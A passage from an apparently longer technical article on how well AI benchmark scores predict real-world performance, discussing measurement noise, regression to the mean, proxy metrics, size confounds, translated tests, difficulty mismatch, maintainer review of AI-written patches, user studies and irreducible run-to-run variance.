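| 500 | 0.74 | 84.4% | 2.4 | 2.4 |
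| 5,000 | 0.97 | 85.8% | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The old slope gives the longer test's score too little weight, which loses much of the improvement. It gives the shorter test's score too much weight, and the predictions become worse than guessing 80% for every model, which gives an error of 9. The same problem arises if a developer fits the line to averages over ten runs and applies it to single runs. A developer can avoid it by estimating the slope on the true score once and multiplying that slope by the reliability of each new test.

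### Why the top scorer should fall back

The prediction of 84.4% for a model that scored 86% is an example of regression to the mean. A very high score is more likely to come from a good model with good luck than from an even better model with bad luck, because there are fewer of the even better models. On a new set of questions, the model would have the same ability but probably less luck, so its expected score is lower.

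The effect is largest for the model at the top of a leaderboard. If 50 models have true accuracies that follow a bell curve with a mean of 80% and a standard deviation of 3 points, and each answers a separate set of 500 questions, the top score will average 87.9%, but the model that gets it will have an average true accuracy of only 85.8%. Its average lead over the runner-up will be 1.4 points in score but 1.0 in true accuracy. The top scorer is still the best choice if nothing else is known about the models, and a lower score on a retest wouldn't mean it had got worse.

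If other evidence puts a model in a stronger group, such as the latest releases from leading developers, its score should fall back less, towards that group's average. Selective reporting increases the expected fall because it adds luck to the published score. A developer who tests five equally good versions of a model and publishes only the best result gains about 2 points on average, if the errors are independent.

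After Hardy and colleagues controlled for noise on the Open LLM Leaderboard, only one model from the top 1% kept its place, while 64% of the bottom 1% kept theirs. Random error alone would affect both ends of the ranking about equally if the scores were spread symmetrically. Either the worst models' scores are further apart than the best models' scores, or something besides luck, such as tuning for the leaderboard, raised the scores at the top.

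### Floors and ceilings

So far an error of one point has meant the same thing everywhere on the scale, which is only roughly true. Accuracy usually follows an S-shaped curve as capability increases. It is flat at the bottom, where nearly every question is too hard, and again at the top, where nearly every question is easy. In the flat parts a large difference in capability produces a small difference in score. An error in the score therefore corresponds to an error in capability of about

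$$\text{error in capability} \approx \frac{\text{error in score}}{\text{slope of the curve}}.$$

The curve relating accuracy to capability is often modeled as a logistic function, which has a slope of p(1 − p) at accuracy p. A one-unit increase in capability then raises accuracy from 50% to 73%, but from 95% to only 98%.

| Accuracy | Sampling error with 500 questions (points) | The same error in units of capability | Capability error from a 1-point error in the score |
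|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.2 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 80% | 1.8 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| 95% | 1.0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 99% | 0.4 | 0.45 | 1.01 |

Scores near the top of the scale are less informative about capability, even though their shorter error bars make them look more precise. Errors that don't shrink as accuracy rises are an even bigger problem. A one-point error from the test software matters about 25 times as much at 99% as at 50%. Wrong answer keys also cause the most trouble near the top. If 3% of the keys are wrong, a perfect model scores about 97%, and a model that scores higher has probably matched some of the mistakes.

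Multiple-choice tests measure capability less precisely near the floor than near the ceiling. With four options, a model that can't solve any of the questions still scores about 25% by guessing, and lucky guesses add noise. Suppose a model can solve 5% of 500 questions and guesses the rest. It will score about 29%, with a standard error of 2 points, or 0.57 units of capability. A model that can solve 95% has a standard error of only 0.24 units.

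### Small models and measures other than accuracy

Floors are a practical problem for developers who test ideas on small models before training a large one, because small models fail most reasoning questions. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) showed how much information multiple-choice accuracy loses. They tested five families of models with at most 13 billion parameters and measured how closely results on each question followed the amount of computation used in training.

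On ARC Challenge, a harder set of science questions, the probability that a model gives to the text of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training computation for about 90% of questions. When that probability is calculated as a share of the probability of all the listed options, only about 40% of questions had a correlation that high, and for accuracy the proportion was lower still. The correlation weakens because these scores also depend on the probabilities of the wrong options. A model might double the probability of the right answer from 2% to 4% while a wrong option rises from 1% to 5%. It has learned something about the right answer, but its accuracy on the question drops from 1 to 0. The Brier score, which gives partial credit for confidence in the right option, didn't help much because it depends on the wrong options too.

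Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, looked for a better measure by comparing a 1-billion-parameter model with a 13-billion-parameter model at 15 stages of training. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the small model's accuracy drifted downwards as training went on and barely tracked the large model's accuracy (R² = 0.127). The likelihood that the small model assigned to the reference solutions tracked it much more closely (R² = 0.861).

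Likelihood alone isn't a reliable fix. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, the R² was 0.666 for accuracy but only 0.139 for the likelihood of the reference answers. Koh and colleagues argue that small models give useful likelihoods only for text that resembles their training data, and answer keys often don't. Their method, rBridge, instead measures the likelihood of a worked solution written by a much stronger model, giving more weight to the words that model was most confident about. The R² rose to 0.890 on both tests, and the average over six benchmarks was 0.874, compared with 0.304 for accuracy. Nearly all of the gain came from the worked solutions, which reached 0.867 without the weights.

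These figures come from stages of a single training run in which the large model improves steadily, so any measure that also improves steadily will do well. Choosing between sets of training data is harder. When Koh and colleagues used models of under 100 million parameters to rank 25 datasets for a model of 1.2 billion, rBridge ordered up to 80.8% of pairs correctly. They also applied a line fitted on one dataset to a model trained on another. The line predicted a score of 54.3% on CommonsenseQA when the true score was 44.6%, though most of its other predictions were within 1.5 points.

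Heineman and colleagues found that a benchmark's signal-to-noise ratio predicts decision accuracy, and calculating this ratio takes little compute, so it is a practical way to check whether a benchmark can support such choices. They measure signal as the largest difference between any two models' scores, divided by the average score. They measure noise as the standard deviation of one model's scores over the last few saved copies from its training, again divided by the average.

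They then tried to improve the ratio. Replacing accuracy with the likelihood of the correct answer raised the share of correctly ordered pairs on a set of mathematics problems from 51%, about chance, to 90%. The average over all 30 benchmarks rose from 77.0% to 83.7%. For some benchmarks, however, using likelihood made it harder to predict a large model's actual score. On SQuAD, a reading test, the prediction error grew from 7.6% to 27.8%. Averaging the last few saved copies of both the small and the large models raised the 30-benchmark average by a smaller amount, 2.4 points.

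This measure of noise misses the error from the choice of questions, because every saved copy answers the same ones. Wang criticises studies that only compare repeated runs for the same omission. On SWE-bench Verified, Wang found that this error was only about a sixth as large as the randomness between saved copies from the same training process, so ignoring it may be harmless there. Ignoring it is riskier on a short test whose questions suit some models better than others.

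More questions don't necessarily help either. When Heineman and colleagues kept only the 16 MMLU subjects, out of 57, with the highest signal-to-noise ratios, the share of correctly ordered pairs rose by 2.6 percentage points. Half of the 20 subjects in which at least 5% of questions had errors were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios.

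## Capabilities that the benchmark and the target do not share

In the worked example, the benchmark and the target had a correlation of 0.65. Removing all measurement error from the benchmark and all noise from the target would raise it only to 0.65/√(0.90 × 0.85), or about 0.74. The benchmark would still leave 45% of the variance in the target unexplained, because some capabilities affect only the benchmark score (S) and others affect only performance on the target (T).

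Coding benchmarks often reward skills that real programming doesn't need and fail to test others that it does. A benchmark built from old software bugs typically reuses the tests that programmers wrote when they fixed those bugs. OpenAI points out that such tests can be too strict, because programmers wrote them to check one particular fix, not every fix that would work. Guessing the expected fix raises a model's score but doesn't help anyone with a bug. The tests also don't check whether code is readable and follows the project's conventions, which the people who maintain the software want.

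### Predicting web text and solving problems

Cross-entropy loss is the standard measure of how well a language model predicts text. At each token (a word or part of one), the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Developers like this measure because it falls smoothly as they train models with more computation.

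Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, calculated the loss on 10 million tokens of web text for 18 reasoning models from six families. Chance should have very little influence on a loss measured over that much text, but the loss was still a poor predictor of how the models ranked on six hard benchmarks, with an average Spearman (rank) correlation of 0.36. If the scores were jointly normal, the loss would put about 62% of pairs of models in the right order.

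The correlation was above 0.5 on MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, which cover many academic subjects. It was only 0.25 on a mathematics contest, a programming contest and a set of graduate-level science questions. This may be because predicting web text depends largely on knowledge and the harder problems depend more on reasoning, but six benchmarks are too few to be sure.

Patel and colleagues then had each model read worked solutions written by stronger models. At every token they recorded statistics such as how highly the model ranked the token the stronger model used, and how spread out its predictions were. Ten statistics, each averaged in eight ways, gave 80 numbers for each model on each benchmark. The models never had to write an answer, so the method takes little compute. A weighted sum of the 80 numbers, with weights fitted on four of the benchmarks, ranked the models on the other two with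 an average correlation of 0.81, which corresponds to putting about 81% of pairs of models in the right order.

Better-matched text explains only part of this improvement. The weights were fitted to known benchmark results, which the loss on web text did not use. The best single statistic, which Patel and colleagues also chose using those results, reached 0.54, and a combination of three reached 0.78. They also tried rBridge, the likelihood-based method that tracked a model so well through a training run. It also uses expert solutions, but it reached only 0.33. One possible reason is that likelihood also depends on how familiar a model is with the style of a solution, and this familiarity varies between model families but changes much less within one training run. The 0.81 may be somewhat optimistic for new models, because the final ranking included the models used to fit the weights.

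### Model size as a common cause

Two benchmarks can also correlate without calling on the same ability. Models with more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) do better on most tests. Let Z be the logarithm of a model's parameter count. If size were the only thing connecting X and Y, their correlation would be the product of their correlations with Z. Statisticians remove this contribution with the partial correlation:

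$$r_{XY\cdot Z} = \frac{r_{XY} - r_{XZ}\,r_{YZ}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{XZ}^2)(1 - r_{YZ}^2)}}.$$

Suppose two tests have a correlation of 0.64, and size explains 31% of the variance in each. The partial correlation controlling for size is then (0.64 − 0.31)/0.69, or about 0.48.

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ryan Kearns analyzed Open LLM Leaderboard results on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of multiple-choice tasks that includes parsing logical formulas and detecting sarcasm. After dropping models with missing results, he had 19 tasks and 4,395 models, which ranged from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. The rank correlation between two tasks averaged 0.64 but ranged from 0.11 to 0.93.

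Kearns then fitted an S-shaped curve to each task's scores as a function of log size. Size explained between 12% and 52% of the variance, depending on the task. The differences between the actual scores and the curves still had an average correlation of 0.48 between tasks, three quarters of the average before fitting, although a few pairs of tasks now had slightly negative correlations. Some of the remaining correlation may reflect other common causes that parameter count misses, such as more or better training data.

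An ordinary factor analysis of the same scores produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. Of the 19 tasks, 15 loaded most heavily on it. The analysis used no information about size, but the factor correlated with log size (R² = 0.47). Kearns argues that analysts have mistaken size for a capability, and that a statistical model of benchmark scores should include size explicitly.

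His alternative, the structured capabilities model, first converts each accuracy B to a scale on which an S-shaped curve becomes a straight line. With c as the accuracy from guessing, the converted score is, up to a shift and a rescaling for each task,

$$B' = \log\frac{B - c}{1 - B}.$$

Each capability then depends partly on the number of parameters n, and each converted score depends on several capabilities plus an error of its own:

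$$C_k = w_k \log n + R_k, \qquad B'_i = \sum_k \ell_{ik}\,C_k + E_i.$$

Here R<sub>k</sub> is the part of capability k that size doesn't explain, and ℓ<sub>ik</sub> is the loading of task i on that capability. In this model, three factors account for most of the shared variance (41%, 36% and 14%). Kearns links the first to simple counting and parsing, the second to reasoning and an intuition for meaning, and the third to keeping track of many steps, an ability found mostly in the largest models.

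His results don't establish his conclusion that the dominant factor was an illusion caused by size. When he used the converted scores without including size, the three main factors had almost the same shares (41%, 37% and 14%) as when he included it, so the change of scale seems to have broken up the dominant factor. The new factors also track size about as closely as the old one did, with R² between 0.38 and 0.55. Including size improved two measures of fit that penalise complexity, but other measures got slightly worse.

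Kearns also tested prediction by hiding one task at a time, estimating each model's capabilities from the other 18, and using the lowest 80% of scores on the hidden task to predict the highest 20%. On the converted scale, the mean squared error averaged 1.16 for his method and 1.47 for an existing one that summarises scores without allowing for errors specific to each test. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single task. Predictions from parameter count alone had a much larger error of 3.56, so the scores contain a good deal of useful information that parameter count does not.

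### When size is part of the capability

Larger models may score higher because they are more capable, in which case adjusting for size removes part of what the benchmark is supposed to measure. Hardy and colleagues analysed the same leaderboard and found some support for this view. They separated a general factor from factors specific to each of six benchmarks, and estimated how each factor changed with model size after allowing for who submitted a model and how its developers had tuned it.

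The general factor rose strongly with size. The reliability of this relationship, meaning its stability across repeated analyses, was 0.97 out of 1, while a similar index for raw benchmark scores was only 0.53. Among the benchmark-specific factors, only the one for MMLU-Pro, a test of broad academic knowledge, rose substantially with size. The estimated effects for the other five were small, with reliabilities below 0.4. Size therefore seems to raise scores mostly through whatever the benchmarks have in common, which need not be a single ability.

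Which correlation to use depends on the decision. A company choosing among models of very different sizes can use the ordinary correlation, because differences due to size will probably carry over to its own work. For two typical BIG-Bench Hard tasks, that correlation is 0.64, which means that the model with the higher score on one task also does better on the other in about 73% of pairs of models. A developer comparing versions of a 7-billion-parameter model should expect a correlation nearer to 0.48, or 67% of pairs, because the versions are all the same size.

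The adjusted figure is also the better guide to whether improving one score will improve another. Suppose larger models are better at both arithmetic and recognising sarcasm, but through separate abilities. The two scores will correlate across all models, yet training a small model on arithmetic won't help it with sarcasm. The same caution applies to release date, because Zhu found that it tracks the leading factor among newer models.

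### Translated tests and native ones

*Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether machine-translated versions of MMLU add anything to what model size already predicts. Researchers often use these translations to test models in languages other than English. The study compared them with tests written in Estonian, Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Lithuanian, using 29 models ranging from under 2 billion to over 70 billion parameters.

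A first regression predicted each model's score on a native test from the model's size and its score on a reading test in the same language. A second regression added the model's score on translated MMLU. The increase in R² is the share of variance in the native score that the translated test explains beyond the first two predictors.

| Native test | Kendall's τ with translated MMLU | Increase in R² | Evidence that it adds information |
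|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish university entrance and licensing exams | 0.89 | 0.128 | Robust |
| Lithuanian exam questions | 0.87 | 0.076 | Robust |
| Norwegian broadcaster's quiz | 0.85 | 0.041 | Robust |
| Estonian school exams | 0.88 | 0.024 | Robust |
| Estonian exam questions from another collection | 0.72 | 0.059 | Marginal |
| Danish citizenship tests | 0.82 | 0.009 | Marginal |
| Facts about Swedish people and events | 0.51 | 0.035 | None |

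Thellmann and colleagues called the evidence robust only if the improvement was significant with all 29 models and stayed significant after leaving out each of 17 model families in turn. They also resampled the models many times and required the effect's confidence interval to exclude zero.

The Danish results show that agreement between rankings is not enough to justify using a translated test in place of a native one. A τ of 0.82 means that the two tests put about 91% of pairs of models in the same order, but a model's size and reading score already predict most of that order, and translated MMLU explains less than 1% more of the variance. With the Estonian school exams, the mistake would be to dismiss a small increase in R². The translated test raised R² by only 0.024, but size and reading score had already explained 95.4% of the variance, so it accounted for about half of what remained.

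Translated MMLU helped most in predicting scores on the Swedish exams, which cover subjects that students learn in many countries. It didn't clearly help predict scores on the test of Swedish people and events, where the apparent increase of 0.035 could easily be chance with only 29 models (p = 0.24). That test was also the only native one on which models wrote their own answers instead of choosing from a list, so Thellmann and colleagues can't tell how much of the failure comes from local knowledge and how much from the format. Local content doesn't always make the prediction fail, since translated MMLU still helped predict scores on the Norwegian quiz, which has plenty of it. All the translations came from DeepL, so other translations might do better or worse.

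### Easy questions and hard ones

A benchmark can cover the right subject but have too many questions at the wrong level of difficulty. Suppose 80% of a benchmark's questions are easy and 20% are hard, while the work a company needs done has the opposite mix.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on easy questions | 90% | 95% |
| Accuracy on hard questions | 50% | 40% |
| Benchmark score (80% easy) | 82% | 84% |
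| Target score (80% hard) | 58% | 51% |

Model B leads by 2 points on the benchmark and trails by 7 on the target. The individual questions are sound, and adding more in the same proportions would only make the misleading result more precise.

In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on how much this can change the gap between two models. They place all questions on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1. Let W be the average distance that the benchmark's questions would have to move along this scale to match the target's mix, and let L be the fastest rate at which the gap between the two models changes with difficulty. Then

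$$|\text{gap on the benchmark} - \text{gap on the target}| \le L \times W.$$

If the easy questions in the example are at 0.2 and the hard ones at 0.8, matching the target means moving 60% of the questions by 0.6, so W is 0.36. The gap between the models changes by 15 points over a distance of 0.6, so L is 0.25. The limit is 0.25 × 0.36, or 9 points, which equals the change from a 2-point lead to a 7-point deficit. Whenever the gap on the target is larger than L × W, the benchmark ranks the two models correctly.

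Sun and colleagues estimated the difficulty of the questions in 25 benchmarks from the results of models with a wide range of abilities. As no single target applies to all of them, they compared each benchmark with an even spread of difficulty. Ten of the 25 had a W of 0.10 or more:

| Benchmark | Subject | W |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | School science | 0.178 |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 0.164 |
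| MBPP+ | Short programming problems | 0.163 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 0.159 |
| MedQA | Medical exams | 0.157 |
| HumanEval | Short programming problems | 0.148 |
| MMLU-Pro Biology | Biology | 0.125 |
| Minerva-Math | Mathematics | 0.122 |
| MMLU-Pro Physics | Physics | 0.121 |
| MMLU-Pro Chemistry | Chemistry | 0.114 |

With the same L as in the example, the mismatch on MATH-500 could change the gap between two models by up to 4 points. But an even spread is only a neutral reference. If most of a hospital's questions are easy, an uneven benchmark may suit it better. W has no direction, so a high value could mean that a benchmark has too many easy questions or too many hard ones.

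Sun and colleagues estimated difficulty with a method that gives each model a single ability. If models did have only one ability, the more capable of two models would have the better chance on every question, and changing the mix of questions could change the size of its lead but not reverse it. The reversal in the example requires two models with different strengths, such as care on routine questions and ingenuity on hard ones. Changing the difficulty of the questions then also changes how much each ability matters, just as changing their subject does.

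Some benchmarks also have gaps, which are ranges of difficulty that no question covers. In eight of the 25, the largest gap took up at least a tenth of the difficulty scale. It took up 18% in AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems that developers often use to monitor training, and nearly as much in HumanEval, despite its 164 questions. A model could get much better at problems within such a gap without scoring any higher, however many times it repeated the test. Sun and colleagues added three questions to each of eight benchmarks, using a language model to rewrite existing ones. This reduced the combined length of the three largest gaps by 21% to 39%.

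### Would a maintainer accept the code?

The targets discussed so far have all been other tests. Evidence about real work is scarcer, partly because someone has to judge the result or observe how people use it.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four people who maintain software projects to review 296 AI-written patches for bugs in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from five models released between 2024 and late 2025. The maintainers covered three of the benchmark's twelve projects, and METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the approval rates for AI patches by 0.68, so a rate of 34% became 50%.

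Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' approval rate averaged 24 points below the benchmark score (standard error 2.7). The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's standards, and some broke other parts of the program or didn't fix the bug.

METR also found that GPT-5 was substantially worse at code quality than Anthropic's models, so a ranking by test results can differ from a ranking by what maintainers would accept. The tests rarely rejected good work. Maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 bugs and found valid ones for only one bug. In this sample, the benchmark's omissions were a bigger problem than excessive strictness.

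The models had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a patch after a reviewer's comments. METR says better instructions might fix many of the problems, so the 24 points may not be a lasting limit on what these models can do. Newer models may also do better.

### Better models, same reports

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) ran a randomised trial with over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. They worked on tasks such as revising a financial report or analysing an experiment, which took about 26 minutes on average. Merali randomly assigned them either no AI or one of 13 language models. Experienced professionals graded the results out of 7, and good grades doubled the participants' pay.

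Merali also had the models work alone on the tasks that required only analysis and writing. The models' grades rose by about half a point for every tenfold increase in training computation, and the best models averaged more than 6. People averaged 3.5 without AI and 4.3 with it, but the amount of computation used to train their model made no detectable difference to their grades (p ≈ 0.85). People improved the weaker models' drafts but made the strongest models' work worse.

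A benchmark that ranked these models perfectly by the quality of their own work would therefore have barely predicted the quality of the reports that people produced with them. That quality depended on how people used the drafts. How people used the models also mattered when members of the public consulted them about medical symptoms. Newer models did not improve the quality of the reports, but each year of progress in the models reduced the time that people took by about 8% (p ≈ 0.04), so the result might be different for speed. The participants used a simple chat window with few tools, and working with a modern agent could change both results.

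### Losing a better model for 19 days

Comparisons between people who use different models are hard to interpret because the people may also differ in skill or work on different tasks. On June 12, 2026, a US export control directive cut off all customers' access to Claude Fable 5. Most programmers who had been using it switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which had scored 10.8 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult real software problems. They regained access to Fable 5 on July 1.

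Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed 297 of these programmers on GitHub, where people share and review code. Hua measured the share of their proposed code changes that became part of a project within seven days, and compared it with the same share for 8,908 programmers who never used Fable 5, so changes over time that affected both groups cancel out. Access to Fable 5 raised the share by 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to 4.3.

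This interval is less reassuring than it looks because the programmers already got about 93% of their changes accepted, so an increase of 4.3 points would have eliminated more than half of the failures. They also didn't use Fable 5 for everything, and only 27% of their changes after the suspension named it.

Hua got a more precise result from five ordinary upgrades, in which 1,208 programmers chose to switch to newer Claude models. SWE-Bench Pro scores rose by at least 5 points with each upgrade, but the share of accepted changes changed by −0.9 points (interval −1.9 to 0.2). The number of accepted changes per week didn't rise significantly either. People who choose to upgrade may differ from those who don't, but that would more likely exaggerate the benefit than hide it.

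Hua suggests that programmers mostly give models tasks that older models can already do. This would be a difficulty mismatch, with the newer model's advantage being on harder problems than the ones people give it. The descriptions of the changes gave no sign that people set harder tasks after upgrading.

The measure of success was also lenient. In a sample of 2,019 changes, the programmers who proposed them had merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. Acceptance therefore mostly means that the programmer who proposed a change was satisfied with it. The maintainers in METR's study judged code for projects they were responsible for, and a better model might still make a difference to reviewers like them.

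## Noise in the target that no benchmark can predict

A Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another on an expense reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on real business software. Its capabilities were the same both times, so knowing them better would not have helped predict the difference. This kind of variation is irreducible noise, the part of the target that stays uncertain even when one knows every relevant capability.

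If K stands for everything known in advance, the variance of the target splits into two parts:

$$\text{var}(Y) = \text{var}(E[Y \mid K]) + E[\text{var}(Y \mid K)].$$

The best prediction is E[Y | K], the average outcome given what is known. The last term is the mean squared error of that prediction, the lowest that any predictor using the same knowledge can achieve. In the running example, it is the 0.15 that remains after accounting for both the shared factor and the target-specific ability.

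### Noise depends on what one knows

Some differences in a model's success rate between customers are noise only to people who don't know which agent software each customer uses. An agent consists of a model and software that gives it tools and carries out its commands. Suppose a model completes 70% of tasks with one company's agent software and 40% with another's, and half of its customers use each. Someone who knows only which model the customers use should predict 55% for every customer. This prediction typically misses by about 16 points over 100 tasks and would still miss by 15 over a million. Someone who also knows which software each customer uses can predict 70% or 40%, and will typically miss by less than 5 points over 100 tasks.

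Differences between users also add noise. Nobody can tell from a model's name whether a patient will mention all their symptoms, but a reader can see it in a transcript of the conversation.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated the reliability of rankings from nine agent benchmarks. Reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for ranking combinations of a model and its agent software, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for ranking models regardless of the software. The lowest figure, 0.148, was for Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark. Adding an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise it only to 0.153. These estimates are rough because each benchmark had results from only two or three kinds of agent software.

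Statisticians call irreducible uncertainty "aleatoric" and uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge "epistemic". *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) argues that observing more features of a case can turn one into the other. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) adds that some uncertainty stays the same however much data one collects from the usual source, yet a single observation from somewhere else removes it. For example, more leaderboard results won't show how a model works with a hospital's own software, but a short trial at the hospital might.

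### One attempt and the average of many

Let p be the probability that a model succeeds at a task, and let Y be 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Someone who predicts q has an expected squared error of

$$E[(Y - q)^2] = p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (p-q)^2.$$

A perfect predictor would set its prediction q equal to the true success probability p, but its expected squared error on a single attempt would still be p(1 − p). When p is 70%, this is 0.21, or a root-mean-square error of about 46 percentage points. If the target is the average of N independent attempts, the minimum expected squared error falls to p(1 − p)/N.

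The table compares a perfect forecast of 70% with a forecast of 75%, which is 5 points too high.

| Attempts averaged | Typical error of the perfect forecast (points) | Typical error of the 75% forecast (points) | Share of the 75% forecast's squared error that better knowledge would remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.8 | 46.1 | 1% |
| 10 | 14.5 | 15.3 | 11% |
| 100 | 4.6 | 6.8 | 54% |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 5.2 | 92% |

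For a single attempt, the two forecasts are almost equally bad. A better benchmark can make a large difference to a company that runs thousands of tasks but hardly any to someone who needs one task done. This holds only when attempts are independent, which they aren't if a server fault spoils many at once.

Real agents also have stable average scores but unstable results on individual tasks. One coding agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested on SWE-bench Verified solved an average of 34.4% of the tasks, with a standard deviation of only 1.5 points between runs. But it solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once in five attempts and only 15.5% in all five, so its results varied on more than a third of the tasks. In *AgentLens* (2026), another evaluation of coding agents, the overall scores from five runs of the same model had a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale, but on 16 of the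 32 scenarios the agent passed the formal checks in some runs and failed them in others.

In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave agents a single task: improve a program that predicts which US flights will leave late. They scored each program by the chance that it ranks a late flight above one that left on time. Three agents did this about 52 times each with a smaller and a larger model from the same family. The larger model scored 0.0091 higher on average, a difference of about seven standard errors. But when comparing one run of each, the smaller model scored higher 28% of the time.

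This noise can also be useful. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka made three attempts with the same model and kept the best one that followed the task's rules. This typically improved the result by 0.0081, nearly as much as switching to the larger model did.

### The ceiling on R²

Write the target as Y = θ + N, where θ is a model's true performance and N is noise that nobody can know in advance. For any prediction f,

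$$E[(Y - f)^2] = E[(\theta - f)^2] + \text{var}(N) \ge \text{var}(N).$$

Dividing by the variance of Y and subtracting from 1 gives

$$R^2 \le 1 - \frac{\text{var}(N)}{\text{var}(Y)} = \text{rel}(Y).$$

The target's reliability is therefore the highest R² that any predictor can reach, and the square root of that reliability is the highest correlation. In the running example, the maximum R² is 0.85, and the benchmark's R² of 0.42 is about half of that.

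The ceiling can be very low. Suppose models have true success rates that average 70%, with a standard deviation of 10 points:

| Attempts per model | Highest possible R² | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

A correlation of 0.22 usually looks like a failed prediction, but with one attempt per model it is the best that anyone could do.

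*Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) derives the same limit on correlation for programs that predict human marks on essays, where the noise comes from inconsistent marking. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) applies the limit to predicting which problems a language model will get better at through reinforcement learning. Separate training runs mostly improved on the same problems, which put the limit at about 0.89 to 0.94. When gains were measured from independent baselines, the limits were only 0.80 and 0.84, presumably because an error in a shared baseline makes the gains in different runs look more alike than they are.

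One can also estimate the ceiling on R² from published repeat runs. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents can speed up programs, reports three runs for each of eight agents. Run-to-run variance averages about 6 squared points, while the agents' true scores have a variance of about 54. The ceiling on R² for predicting scores from a single run is therefore 54/(54 + 6), or 0.90. Without the best and worst agents, it falls to about 0.77, because the remaining agents' scores are closer together. With so few agents, both figures are approximate.

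### Judging forecasts against a noisy target

Nobody can observe θ directly, so researchers have to judge forecasts against a noisy measurement of it. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, show what this does when the measurement is a model's score s on n questions that the forecaster has not seen. For a forecast q,

$$E[(q - s)^2] = E[(q - \theta)^2] + \frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{n}.$$

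There is no cross term because the error in s averages zero and is unrelated to q. The last term doesn't depend on the forecast, so noise in the target adds the same amount to every forecaster's mean squared error.

For a model with a true success rate of 70%, a forecast that is typically 3 points off and another that is typically 6 points off would appear as follows:

| Size of the target test | Perfect forecast | Forecast 3 points off | Forecast 6 points off |
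|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tasks | 10.2 | 10.7 | 11.9 |
| 500 tasks | 2.0 | 3.6 | 6.3 |

On the 20-task test, a forecast that is only 3 points from the truth appears to be off by 10.7 points. The better forecast still has the lower expected error, and the difference in mean squared error is 27 squared points on either test, but detecting it on the short test takes results from many more models. Subtracting the noise variance from the measured mean squared error gives an estimate of the true error, although the estimate may be negative when there are few models. This constant difference is specific to squared error. With mean absolute error, which Krumdick and colleagues use in their experiments, the noise adds a different amount to each forecast's error.

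The equation no longer holds if some of the questions used to make the forecast also count towards the target. If the target is the score on all n questions, and the forecaster has already seen the results on m of them, the expected error becomes

$$E[(q - s_n)^2] = E[(q - \theta)^2] + \frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{n} - \frac{2m}{n}\,\text{cov}(q, s_m).$$

The covariance term rewards a forecast for repeating luck already in the target. Suppose two forecasters predict a model's score on a test of 100 tasks. One knows that the model's true success rate is 70%, while the other just repeats its score on 80 of the tasks.

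| Typical error (points) | Knows the true rate | Repeats the score on 80 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Against the true rate | 0 | 5.1 |
| Against all 100 tasks | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| Against the other 20 tasks | 10.2 | 11.5 |

Judged against all 100 tasks, repeating the score looks twice as accurate as knowing the truth. That comparison is fine for someone who wants to estimate the score on those tasks without running them all, but it misranks the forecasters for anyone who wants to know how the model will do on other tasks of the same kind.

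### When the tasks stay the same

A published benchmark usually has a fixed set of tasks, so the effect of which tasks its makers happened to choose doesn't change from run to run. If the set is easy for every model, a prediction rule fitted to earlier results accounts for that. The set may also suit one model more than others, but that advantage recurs on every run. Another benchmark may fail to predict the advantage, but it isn't irreducible noise.

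Only run-to-run variation limits how well one can predict the reported score. If a model solves task i with probability p<sub>i</sub>, and its attempts at different tasks are independent, the variance between runs is

$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(1-p_i).$$

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and a model solves half of them 95% of the time and the other half 45% of the time. Its average score is 70%, with a standard deviation of 3.8 points between runs. Drawing a new set of tasks for every run would increase the standard deviation to 4.6 points. A model that always solved the same 70 tasks and always failed the other 30 would score 70% on every run of the original set.

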